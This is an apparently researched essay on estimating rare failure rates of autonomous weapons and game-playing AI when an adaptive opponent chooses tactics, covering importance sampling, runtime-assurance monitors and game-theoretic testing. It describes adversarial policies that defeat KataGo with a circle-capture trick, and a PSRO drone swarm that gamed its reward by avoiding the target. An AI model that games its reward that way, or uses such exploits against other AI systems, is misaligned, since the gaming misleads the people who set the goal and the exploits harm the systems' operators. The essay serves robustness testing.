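Suppose a system has 40 failures in its first 1,000 hours of testing, and the total grows with the square root of test time as engineers fix the faults. After 1,000 hours the system fails about once per 50 hours, and after 4,000 hours about once per 100 hours. Reaching one failure per 10,000 hours would take 40 million hours of testing. A growth curve is useful for managing a programme whose prototype still fails often, but it has the same problem as direct simulation when failures become rare, because it cannot be fitted without any failures.

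The guidebook notes that most such models don't account for changes in the environment. If testers move on to harder scenarios as the weapon improves, they could see a flat curve even though the weapon would now fail less often in the original scenarios. If each stage drew its scenarios from a known distribution, it could help to reweight every stage's results to one common distribution p before plotting the failure rates.

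The Department also states in the guidebook that complete testing before a weapon enters service is often impossible, and that many failures with serious consequences are very rare. It recommends continuing to monitor and test the weapon after it enters service. It also recommends runtime assurance, a separate program that monitors the autonomous software and takes over when it leaves safe limits. If the weapon has a validated program of this kind, the Department accepts weaker evidence for certification, because the tester has to show only that the weapon stays within defined risk limits. But the program can also fail by missing a dangerous situation, and the probability of that may be just as hard to measure.

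### From the rules to practice

The guidance doesn't show which methods weapons programmes use. DOT&E's phrase about the latest science is broad enough to include importance sampling, and a contractor could use the method without an official recommendation. The manual on autonomous systems also applies to programmes under special access controls, which add extra secrecy, so outsiders can't judge from public documents how widely testers use a method.

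The F-35 fighter programme depends heavily on simulation. DOT&E credits the Joint Simulation Environment with making adequate testing of the aircraft possible, including realistic scenarios with many threats at once. The results informed the decision on full-rate production in the $2 trillion programme. But pilots fly these simulated missions in real time, so the missions can't be repeated the millions of times that direct simulation of very rare failures requires. Delecki and colleagues could estimate a failure probability for the F-16's ground avoidance software because their simulation needed no pilot and its disturbances were sensor errors with an assumed distribution.

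A weapon's p can also change after testing ends. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Crews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. Testers couldn't reweight stored simulations of attacks on buildings to cover this use, because none of those runs would contain a moving target.

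## Does the estimate survive when an opponent chooses the scenario?

The GBU-12's base distribution, p, changed because its own crews found a new use for the bomb. An enemy can change p too, and will try to change it in whatever direction makes the weapon fail. Importance sampling still gives an unbiased estimate of how often the weapon fails against the opponent described in p, but the real opponent may behave quite differently.

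### The opponent policy inside p

When a weapon faces an opponent, each scenario has two parts. The opponent chooses a tactic a, such as a direction of approach, a type of decoy or a jamming frequency. Chance supplies the rest, including wind and sensor noise. The probability of a scenario under p is then

p(scenario) = π(a) × p(chance events | a)

where π is the opponent policy and π(a) is the probability that the opponent uses tactic a. If F(a) is the chance that the weapon fails against tactic a, the failure probability is

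P(π) = the sum of π(a) × F(a) over all tactics

A good simulator can supply F(a). It can't supply π(a), which depends on what somebody on the other side decides. The argument against trusting the estimate follows from this:

1. Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate of P(π) for the policy π that the tester wrote into p.
2. If the opponent follows a different policy π′, the true failure probability is P(π′). Extra runs bring the estimate closer to P(π), but they don't close the gap between P(π) and P(π′).
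3. The opponent chooses π′, possibly after learning how the weapon behaves.
4. P(π) is an average of the values F(a), so an opponent can raise it to the largest of them by using that tactic every time.

This problem differs from ordinary errors in p, such as a wrong standard deviation for a sensor, because an opponent can learn what a weapon handles badly and do it more often. Gusts, for example, don't become stronger just because a weapon handles strong gusts badly.

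### A tactic that occurs 1% of the time

Suppose the tester assumes that the opponent uses tactic A in 1% of engagements, and that A makes the weapon fail 20% of the time. Against every other tactic, the weapon fails once in 10,000 engagements. The failure probability is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.21%. The table shows what happens if the opponent uses A more or less often:

| Share of engagements in which the opponent uses A | Failure probability | Compared with the estimate |
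|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.05 times |
| 1% (assumed) | 0.21% | the same |
| 10% | 2.0% | 10 times |
| 50% | 10% | 48 times |
| 100% | 20% | 95 times |

If the tester draws A in half of the runs, importance sampling reaches a relative error of 10% in about 5,300 runs, compared with 47,500 for direct simulation. About 2,650 of those runs use A and about 530 of them fail, so the tester has also measured the 20% failure rate under A quite precisely. Importance sampling then multiplies each of these failures by a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, because A is rare under p. The weighted estimate is correct for the assumed opponent, but it doesn't show the 20% failure rate, which matters most against an opponent who has found the weakness.

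The opponent can find A without understanding the weapon's software. Over 1,000 engagements under the assumed policy, the opponent uses A about ten times, and it succeeds about twice. The other 990 engagements produce about 0.1 failures in total. An opponent who repeats whatever worked last time will soon be using A.

### Tactics that p leaves out

Suppose the opponent also has tactic B, a decoy that the testers have never seen, which defeats the weapon 90% of the time, and that p gives B a probability of zero. If the tester simulates a similar decoy anyway, its weight is zero divided by q, so the failures it causes add nothing to the estimate. If the proposal also leaves B out, the simulator never runs it. Either way, the estimate stays at 0.21% and is still unbiased for the failure probability under p.

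The tester could set aside 1% of the probability for unknown tactics, though that figure would be a guess. Nobody can simulate an unknown tactic, so its failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the total failure rate anywhere from 0.21% to 1.21%.

Armed forces create such gaps on purpose. They keep some ways of operating a radar, radio, jammer or weapon, called wartime reserve modes, out of use until war or an emergency, because an enemy who had seen them could prepare a response. For example, a radar might use only some of its frequencies in peacetime and keep the rest, or an unusual pulse pattern, for combat.

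Surveillance can't reveal how often an enemy will use such a mode. The ACAS X team could learn p from nine months of radar tracks because airline pilots have no reason to hide how they fly. If an intelligence service records 10,000 independent transmissions from an enemy radar and never hears a particular frequency, it can conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the radar uses that frequency in fewer than 0.03% of its peacetime transmissions. Recording for longer without hearing it would lower that figure but would still give no limit on wartime use. A force also has the most reason to hide the modes that work best, so the tactics missing from the record are likely to be the ones with the highest F(a).

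### How a search agent differs from an opponent

Adaptive stress testing does not fully address this problem, although Lee and colleagues describe the search agent as one that "acts as an adversary to the system under test". The log-probabilities in the agent's reward subtract 4.6 points for a tactic with a probability of 1% under p and 13.8 points for one with a probability of one in a million. If both tactics defeat the weapon, the agent gets a higher reward for the first.

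That penalty makes sense for airliners, but a real opponent has to weigh the money, fuel, ammunition and risk a tactic involves, and these may have little to do with how common the tactic has been. Drivers hardly ever swerve into oncoming traffic at the last moment, but a driver who intended to cause a crash might well do so.

In other ways the search agent is stronger than any opponent. It can control the wind, sensor noise and the pilot's reaction time at once and replay the same encounter thousands of times, whereas an enemy controls only its own forces and usually can't repeat an engagement. AST may therefore report failures that no enemy could bring about. It may also rank an enemy's best tactic near the bottom because that tactic has a low probability under p.

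### An attacker who chooses at random

In Krall, Kuhl and Yang (2020), in *Estimation of cyber network risk using rare event simulation*, the danger comes entirely from an opponent. They simulated an attacker breaking into the computer network of a hypothetical healthcare facility, whose layout they based on a student hacking competition. The attacker starts outside the network and makes up to ten attempts. For each attempt, the simulator does the following:

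1. It picks one of the vulnerable machines that the attacker can reach, with equal probability for each.
2. It picks a service (a program running on that machine), favouring those that Krall and colleagues judged more interesting to an attacker.
3. It decides at random whether the attempt succeeds, using a probability based on standard severity scores for software vulnerabilities.

The proposal distribution raises the success probabilities, and the weights correct for this. Doubling the probabilities cut the computation needed by about 83%. Krall and colleagues aimed for a 95% confidence interval within 10% of the estimate, so the simulation error was small.

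They ran the model with two kinds of attacker. A depth-first attacker carries on from the machine it broke into most recently. A breadth-first attacker considers every machine that it can reach from any machine it already controls. The table gives the probability that each attacker reaches the four servers holding valuable data:

| Server | Depth-first attacker | Breadth-first attacker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
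| FILES | 20.6% | 3.6% | 5.7 |
| DB01 | 6.5% | 2.3% | 2.8 |
| DB02 | 3.2% | 1.2% | 2.6 |
| STORAGE | 0.46% | 0.0032% | 147 |

The estimated risk to STORAGE, the most valuable server, changes by a factor of 147 depending on the attacker's rule. The best defence also depends on that rule. Of the four network changes Krall and colleagues tested, making one connection one-way protected STORAGE best against the depth-first attacker. Adding a second gateway server worked best against the breadth-first attacker, cutting the risk by 62%, but it cut the risk by only 28% against the depth-first attacker.

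Neither attacker is trying to reach STORAGE, and neither has a map of the network. An attacker who knew the way, had to break into three machines in turn, and succeeded in 20% of attempts would reach STORAGE within ten attempts about 32% of the time, which is 70 times the higher of the two estimates. The 20% success rate is within the range that Krall and colleagues' formula gives for these services. They suggest that a later version could have the attacker switch between search strategies, which would be more realistic, but the attacker would still follow a rule that the tester had written.

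### Go programs that lose to a bad player

The clearest evidence that opponents find rare weaknesses comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, making only legal moves. It could get the output of KataGo's neural network for any position but had no access to the network's internals.

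The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move, a setting that Wang and colleagues judge to be much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It wins by drawing KataGo into forming a large circle of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

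David Wu, who created KataGo, estimated in a comment on the post *Go has been un-solved* that large circles open to capture probably arise in fewer than 0.1% of normal games. He thinks the network learned a way of counting a group's free neighbouring points that fails when the group loops back on itself, and that the training games contained too few loops to correct it. If p describes ordinary games, this weakness can cause a loss in at most 0.1% of them, by his estimate. Against the attacker, KataGo lost 97% of games, about 1,000 times that rate. The circle is a real example of tactic A, and its gap is much larger than the one in the invented example.

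KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with circles. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. By the rule of three, its true win rate was below about 6%, which was a sound estimate for that attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved network. The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo now searched 4,096 positions per move.

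Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest with later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. In the first, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, so that each learned to beat the other. In the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table includes the earlier results, and in every row the researchers had trained the attacker against the system it faced:

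| System | Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on positions with circles | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Added positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
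| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated training against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute where several of the researchers worked. All the attacks in the table use circles. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without circles, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't legally take one back. It beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

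The defences did make attacks harder. A new attacker trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. But circles can differ in size, location and what they enclose, and a defence against one variant often fails against another. People can handle all these variants about equally easily. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer points out that the number of possible variants is enormous, and that an attacker has little reason to look for a second after finding one that works. The attacks researchers have found are therefore a poor guide to how many remain.

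### Failures that repeat

Even a correct failure probability doesn't show whether failures will happen one at a time or all together. Suppose a weapon fails in one engagement in 1,000. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 engagements is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, and the chance that all 100 fail is 10⁻³⁰⁰. But if an opponent has a tactic that works every time, all 100 can fail.

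The two cases can have exactly the same failure probability. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the opponent enters the war with such a tactic, and that the weapon never fails otherwise:

| | Independent failures | One repeatable tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability per engagement | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average number of failures in 100 engagements | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.5% | 0.1% |
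| Chance that all 100 fail | 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

A simulation that draws a new scenario for every run can't distinguish scattered failures from simultaneous ones, because it treats every engagement as separate. A commander could tolerate losing one interceptor in 1,000, but losing a whole air defence network on the same night could decide a war.

One of Scharre's main arguments in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) against weapons that choose targets without human approval is that weapons of the same type run the same software, so they share any flaw. His example is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first case, the system mistook a Tornado jet for a missile, the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft failed, and the operators trusted the system. Scharre thinks the same conditions would probably have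 arisen again. Human operators could stop the system after each mistake, whereas a fully autonomous version might have kept firing until it ran out of missiles.

No enemy caused those accidents, but they show how much a failure rate depends on what the failures are divided by. The two aircraft made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements. With 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, the Patriots had millions of opportunities to make such a mistake, so the rate per opportunity was about one in a million or lower. An enemy who learned to recreate the conditions on purpose could make the rate per opportunity useless for predicting future failures.

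Scharre calls this behavioural hacking, which means exploiting a system's predictable behaviour without breaking into its software. Testers want a weapon to be predictable so that its operators know what it will do, but an opponent can learn this too. His example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the US stock market fell by nearly 10% within minutes. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market. Scharre acknowledges that researchers dispute the causes of the crash, so it is weaker evidence than the Go results. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but he points out that war has no equivalent.

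### Can a tester simply estimate the opponent's policy?

Many statisticians treat probability as a degree of belief. On this view, an analyst who has studied the enemy is entitled to give tactic A a probability of 1%, just as a forecaster can give a probability for an election result. The 0.21% is then an unbiased estimate of the failure rate the analyst should expect. This use of probability is legitimate, and decisions about weapons need some judgement of this kind.

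But the analyst should allow for the possibility that the opponent learns. Before running the simulations, 1% may be a reasonable guess. Afterwards, the analyst knows that A defeats the weapon one time in five, and has to consider whether the opponent will discover this too. If the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the opponent will find A and then use it every time, the expected failure probability is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.21%, or about 6.1%. This is 29 times the original estimate, and it depends almost entirely on the 30% guess.

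The choice of which weapon to buy can also depend on the analyst's guess. Suppose a second weapon fails in 0.5% of engagements whatever the opponent does. The first weapon looks better under the assumed policy because it fails in only 0.21%. But the second weapon is better if there is more than about a 1.5% chance that the enemy will find A and always use it. Few analysts could claim to know that the chance is below 1.5%. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past days, but analysts have no comparable record of wars against the same enemy.

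### Opponents with limited means

Another reply is that real opponents are limited and often badly informed. They may not have a copy of the weapon to practise on or know why an attack succeeded. Go is an unusually good place to find weaknesses because Wang and colleagues' attacker could play as many games as it needed against a frozen copy of its opponent. Its training took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor. In Tseng and colleagues' nine-round contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

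This objection has some force. In a war of 50 engagements, an opponent who starts out using A 1% of the time has only about a 10% chance of ever seeing it succeed. Against an opponent who never thinks of A, the weapon fails 0.01% of the time, so the estimate of 0.21% can also be too high.

Opponents may need less information than the objection assumes, though. If the enemy tries A ten times, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, and the other tactics fail so consistently that one success stands out. An attacker also doesn't always need access to the system itself. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the circle strategy by studying the trained attacker's games, then used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team didn't run. The trained attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against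 ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never played. These win rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so it would be expected to win almost no games against such programs. An enemy could study a weapon that it can buy or capture and use what it learns against another.

Limits on the opponent reduce the failure probability, but it stays above the estimate. Suppose the opponent knows about A but has enough equipment to use it in only one engagement in ten. The weapon then fails in 2.0% of engagements, nearly ten times as often as the tester reported. The opponent may also save A for the engagements that matter most.

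## What can still be estimated when the opponent adapts?

A tester who can't predict how often an opponent will use tactic a can still measure F(a), the chance that the weapon fails against that tactic. The options below differ in how they treat the opponent's policy π.

### A failure probability for each tactic

The simplest option leaves π out. The tester fixes one tactic, uses importance sampling over wind, sensor noise and other chance events, and then does the same for the next tactic. The weight of a run is p(chance events | a) divided by q(chance events | a), so no guess about the opponent enters the estimate. Delecki and colleagues' method suits this, because its disturbance distribution can depend on the state of the simulation, and the state can include the tactic. For an invented interceptor, the report might look like this:

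| Tactic | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Direct approach | 0.002% |
| Low approach | 0.03% |
| Decoys | 2% |
| Jamming | 8% |

Readers can apply their own π without new simulations. Someone who expects all four tactics equally often gets a failure probability of 2.5%. Someone who expects jamming once in 100 engagements and a direct approach otherwise gets 0.08%.

Each tactic needs its own proposal distribution, because the noise that matters against decoys may be harmless against a low approach. Estimating all the failure rates is still feasible. If each of 100 tactics defeats the weapon once in 100,000 engagements, direct simulation needs a billion runs in total to estimate every rate with a relative error of 10%. Good proposals that need 1,000 runs per tactic reduce the total to 100,000.

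The table assumes that the opponent can't choose or wait for the conditions it treats as chance. Suppose a weapon fails in 0.1% of engagements in clear weather and 5% in fog, and there is fog 4% of the time. The average failure rate is 0.3%, but an opponent who waits for fog faces a weapon that fails 5% of the time. Any condition the opponent can choose or wait for should therefore be part of the tactic's definition, so "decoys in fog" needs its own row.

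Researchers who train drones against each other already measure performance against particular opponents. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its performance measures for each pair of pursuer and evader policies, and *AgilePE* (2026) compares successive policies in a matrix. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead trains its simulated commanders against an enemy that mixes three behaviours in fixed shares of 40%, 40% and 20%. A win rate averaged over that mix would apply only to an enemy that kept to those shares.

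### The worst tactic

The tester can also report the largest value in the table, F_max. If the weapon's behaviour is fixed, no mixture of tactics can do more damage:

P(π) = the sum of π(a) × F(a) ≤ the sum of π(a) × F_max = F_max

The last step holds because the shares π(a) add up to 1. For the interceptor, the worst-case failure probability is 8%, which an opponent reaches by jamming every time. Mixing tactics helps the opponent only if the weapon changes in response or if equipment is limited. An opponent who can jam in only a tenth of engagements does best to use decoys in the rest, and the failure probability is then 2.6%.

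Calculating this number requires no intelligence about the opponent's preferences, but the list must contain the worst tactic. Uesato and colleagues likewise note that the quickest way to produce a failure is to repeat the starting condition with the highest failure probability. A learned predictor may not find that condition, because the predictor's maximum may be hard to locate and a condition with a high predicted failure probability may have a low true one. So they draw a batch of conditions from p, run the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and start again with a new batch. This search cannot find a tactic that has zero probability under p.

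An incomplete search can underestimate the worst case. If a tester tries 100 tactics drawn at random from a large library, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of the library is worse than the worst one tried. In a library of a million tactics, nearly 30,000 could still be worse, and the opponent could use any of them.

Random error biases the result in the other direction. Suppose 100 tactics all have the same true failure probability, and the tester estimates each with a relative error of 10%. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the largest estimate will be about 25% too high. With 10,000 tactics, it will be about 39% too high. Trying more tactics makes the search more complete but increases this bias.

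The tester can remove the second bias by using the first batch of runs only to choose a tactic, then estimating that tactic's failure probability from new runs. The new estimate is unbiased for the chosen tactic, though that may not be the worst one. If one of the 100 tactics is 10% more dangerous than the others, the tester picks it only about one time in ten. Missing it matters little, because the other tactics are nearly as dangerous.

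For upper bounds to hold for all 100 rows at once, the tester has to compute each one at a higher confidence level, which makes it larger. After n runs without a failure, the bound for each tactic rises from 3/n to 7.6/n. In Dietrich and colleagues' guarantee for weighted runs, the term that allows for rare failures with large weights rises from 8.6W/N to about 19W/N. The tester will also want to run more simulations of the tactics that look dangerous, which invalidates a bound designed for a number of runs fixed in advance. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) uses bounds that hold for every number of runs at once, so the algorithm can use the results so far to decide where to simulate next.

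*A statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events* (Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for estimating rare events in models where some choices have probabilities and others have none. The tool samples schedulers, which are rules for settling the choices without probabilities, in search of the best or worst one. It estimates rare events by importance splitting, another name for multilevel splitting. For a weapon, the scheduler would represent the opponent. Because the tool only samples schedulers, it can miss the worst one.

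### Every distribution near p

A tester who thinks p is roughly right can calculate the highest failure probability among distributions p′ close to p. That maximum depends heavily on how the tester defines "close".

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and p′ give to any one event. If it is at most e, the failure probability under p′ can't exceed P + e. The worst p′ reaches this limit by moving probability e from safe scenarios to certain failures. In the last section's example, an opponent who raises the rare tactic A from 1% to 10% of engagements moves 9% of the probability. The bound is 0.21% + 9%, or about 9.2%, but the true figure is 2.0% because A succeeds only one time in five.

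A tester can instead limit the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of ln(p′/p) under p′. The worst p′ multiplies the probability of every failure by the same factor, so only the total failure probability P′ has to be found:

P′ ln(P′/P) + (1 − P′) ln((1 − P′)/(1 − P)) = the permitted divergence

If P is one in a million and the permitted divergence is 0.1, P′ is about 1.2%. Failures are then 12,000 times as common, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 9.4. But failures make up only 1.2% of the scenarios under p′, and the ratio is close to 1 for the rest, so the average logarithm is only 0.1.

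A biased sensor would raise the failure probability far less than the worst case at the same divergence. Shifting a normal distribution by 0.45 standard deviations also gives a divergence of 0.1, but it raises a probability of one in a million to only about eight in a million. The worst case is more like an opponent who has found a tactic that always works and uses it in 1.2% of engagements.

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain that limiting the average of the log-ratio isn't enough for rare events. The tester also has to limit how often the ratio is very large. They do this with Rényi divergences, a family that puts more emphasis on large ratios, building on bounds by Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*. One member of the family limits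 S, the average of (p′/p)² over scenarios drawn from p. The worst case is then

P′ = P + √((S − 1) × P × (1 − P))

The table compares four limits. They aren't equally strict, so the useful comparison is how each worst case changes when the weapon becomes a thousand times more reliable under p:

| Limit on p′ | Worst case if P is one in a million | Worst case if P is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
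| Total variation distance at most 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence at most 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| Average squared ratio S at most 1.22 | 0.047% | 0.0015% |
| Ratio p′/p never above 1.105 | 1.1 in a million | 1.1 in a billion |

With the first two limits, making the weapon a thousand times more reliable under p hardly changes the worst case. A claimed failure probability of one in a billion holds only if p′ can't make any failure much more likely than p does. Careful measurement may justify that assumption for sensor noise, but nobody can guarantee it for an opponent's choices. A claim of a very low failure rate against an opponent has to rest on the table of tactics, with the failure rate in every row below the claimed figure.

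Birrell and colleagues call the limit a modelling choice and describe each one as a stress test. One of their examples uses 124 battery failure times, with too few early failures to determine how fast the probability falls off at early times. For an opponent, the limit is a guess about behaviour. If p′ differs from p only in how often the opponent uses A, a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.1 allows A's share to rise from 1% to about 8%. A complete switch to A has a divergence of 4.6.

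The Kullback-Leibler and Rényi bounds also don't cover new tactics. If p gives a decoy zero probability and the opponent uses it, the ratio p′/p is infinite, and so are these divergences. A total variation bound can cover this case, but only by assuming that the new tactic always causes failure.

These bounds are more informative for uncertainty about wind or sensors. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) derives bounds on how much a rare-event probability changes when the parameters of p change. The bounds don't depend on which simulation method produced the estimate. A tester could therefore leave the tactic unrestricted and apply a tight bound to the chance events within each row.

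### Letting both sides learn

The worst tactic is the right answer for a weapon whose behaviour is fixed. If the defender can also vary, the tester can treat the contest as a game. Suppose a radar has two settings, with these failure probabilities:

| | Low attack | High attack |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 20% | 1% |
| Setting 2 | 2% | 10% |

A defender who always uses setting 2 has a worst-case failure probability of 10%. One who picks setting 1 at random 30% of the time, and setting 2 otherwise, has a failure probability of about 7.3% against either attack. The opponent can keep it at about 7.3%, whichever setting the defender uses, by attacking low a third of the time. Neither side can then do better by changing alone, so these mixed strategies are a Nash equilibrium. The 7.3% figure applies if the opponent can't see which setting is active and has no other tactics.

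Real games have too many strategies to write out in a table. The double oracle algorithm, which *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) credits to McMahan and colleagues in 2003, builds the table as it goes:

1. Start with a few strategies for each side.
2. Find the equilibrium of this small game.
3. Search for each side's best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture.
4. Add any response that isn't already in the table, and repeat until neither search finds one.

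The algorithm starts with setting 1 and the high attack, adds the low attack, then adds setting 2, and stops at 7.3%. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) follow the same loop but use reinforcement learning for the searches in step 3. *CyGym* (2025) describes this approach for a simulated computer network.

The result depends on those searches. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) notes that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium in a finite number of rounds if both searches always find the best response. If they only approximate it, the algorithm stops at an approximate equilibrium. Suppose a third attack defeats both radar settings 30% of the time and the search misses it. The algorithm still stops at 7.3%, and its output gives no sign of the error. The confidence bounds in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* also lead to a bound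 on how much either side could gain by deviating, but more runs can't reveal a strategy missing from the table.

Exploitability measures how badly a policy does against the opponent best suited to beat it, compared with the equilibrium result. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that nobody can compute it exactly for large games such as two-player no-limit poker, which has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. They hold one player's policy fixed, which turns the game into an ordinary learning problem, and train an attacker against that policy.

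In two small games with known answers, a neural network attacker trained against a player who acts at random won 86% of the maximum possible in one game and 94% in the other. In a larger poker game, a learned attacker won 99% of the maximum against a random player but only 69% against a player who always calls. A simpler attacker with built-in poker rules won only 65% against the random player but 99% against the player who always calls. A learned attacker therefore gives a lower limit on the damage, and a tester should try several kinds of attacker and report the worst result.

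Testing against one strong opponent can understate the possible losses even more. In one of the small games, a standard learning program lost 0.72 per game to an opponent that had computed a strong general strategy. An opponent designed to beat the program would win about 2.4 per game, according to Timbers and colleagues' exact calculation.

Jiang (2026), in *UC-PSRO*, tried the approach on a simulated swarm of 25 drones that had to reach a target defended by air defences and interceptors. All the performance figures were invented, and the work has a single author. At first, the swarm trained by PSRO appeared about a tenth as exploitable as one trained against a scripted enemy, but Jiang then found that both swarms had learned to avoid the target. After Jiang corrected the reward, the attackers' average scores were +0.24 against the PSRO swarm and −0.39 against the other, with standard deviations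 of 0.31 and 1.08 over 20 episodes. The difference was too small to show that either swarm was less exploitable.

The PSRO swarm completed at most 1% of its missions, compared with 23% to 35% for the swarm trained against the scripted enemy. A drone that stays away from the enemy is hard to exploit, so the definition of failure has to include not completing the mission. Jiang also warns that the attackers trained only briefly, so low measured exploitability may just mean that they were weak.

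### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Timbers and colleagues give the main objection to worst-case failure rates. A strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play is better than a player who always resigns, but both lose every game to their worst opponent. Likewise, if every candidate weapon is vulnerable to some tactic that always defeats it, the worst-case failure rate is 100% for all of them and can't help a buyer choose.

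The reply is to report how hard each weakness is to find and use. Timbers and colleagues propose measuring the amount of training an attacker needs. A tester could also group tactics by the means they require, and give the worst case at each level:

| The opponent has | Worst case for weapon 1 | Worst case for weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equipment | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Cheap decoys as well | 20% | 0.5% |
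| A copy of the weapon's software as well | 100% | 100% |

The weapons tie in the overall worst case, but weapon 2 is much better against any opponent who can buy decoys and has no copy of the software. The buyer still has to judge what the opponent has, but that is easier to investigate than how often the opponent will use each tactic, because equipment leaves evidence such as purchases and factories.

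Training time is a less reliable guide to difficulty. The first opponent to find a weakness may need a lot of training, as in the attack on KataGo, but others can then copy the attack with little effort. An opponent may also steal the method or find it by luck.

### Updating the estimate in use

Testers can keep learning about a system while they test it. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) start with a neural network that predicts failures, trained on a different version of the system or on a different system. They draw some test scenarios from p and the rest from scenarios where the network predicts that failure is likely. After every 5,000 tests, they retrain the network on the results. Drawing some scenarios from p caps the weights, as in a defensive mixture.

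The experiments covered two tasks with teams of simulated agents and one with a two-legged robot. After 150,000 tests, average precision, a score that is 1 for a perfect predictor, rose from 0.08 to 0.16 and from 0.12 to 0.59 on the team tasks, and from 0.18 to 0.27 on the robot task.

When tests are scarce, Yang and colleagues combine three ready-made predictors and learn only how much to rely on each. They use importance weights to correct for oversampling dangerous scenarios. After 10,000 tests, the combination scored 0.15, 0.54 and 0.22 on the three tasks, compared with 0.10, 0.21 and 0.21 for retraining. But one of the predictors had been trained on the system under test, so the algorithm mainly had to identify that predictor, and a tester with a new weapon would not have one like it.

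Yang and colleagues' method adapts to the system under test but keeps p fixed. Against an opponent, a tester would also have to update π. Suppose the tester assumes that the opponent uses A 1% of the time and gives that assumption the weight of 100 past engagements. If the opponent then uses A in 10 of the next 50, the estimated share rises to 11 out of 150, or 7.3%, and the estimated failure probability rises from 0.21% to about 1.5%. If those 10 were the last 10 engagements, the opponent has probably switched to A completely, in which case the failure probability is 20%.

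Watching the opponent's tactics gives an earlier warning than counting failures. Under the assumed policy, three uses of A in a row have a probability of one in a million, so the tester can reject that policy after the third, whereas the first failure after a switch to A takes five engagements on average. But the tester has to recognise A when the opponent uses it, and an attack on many sites in one night leaves no time to update.

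An opponent can also mislead the tester by rarely using A until an important engagement. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Online Importance Sampling* (2025) studies a related problem, in which an adversary chooses the data that a sampling algorithm receives. It proves that the algorithm can withstand such an adversary with high probability if it keeps each item with a somewhat higher probability than usual. That guarantee covers data that have already arrived, but a commander needs the failure probability for the next engagement, for which the opponent hasn't yet chosen a tactic.
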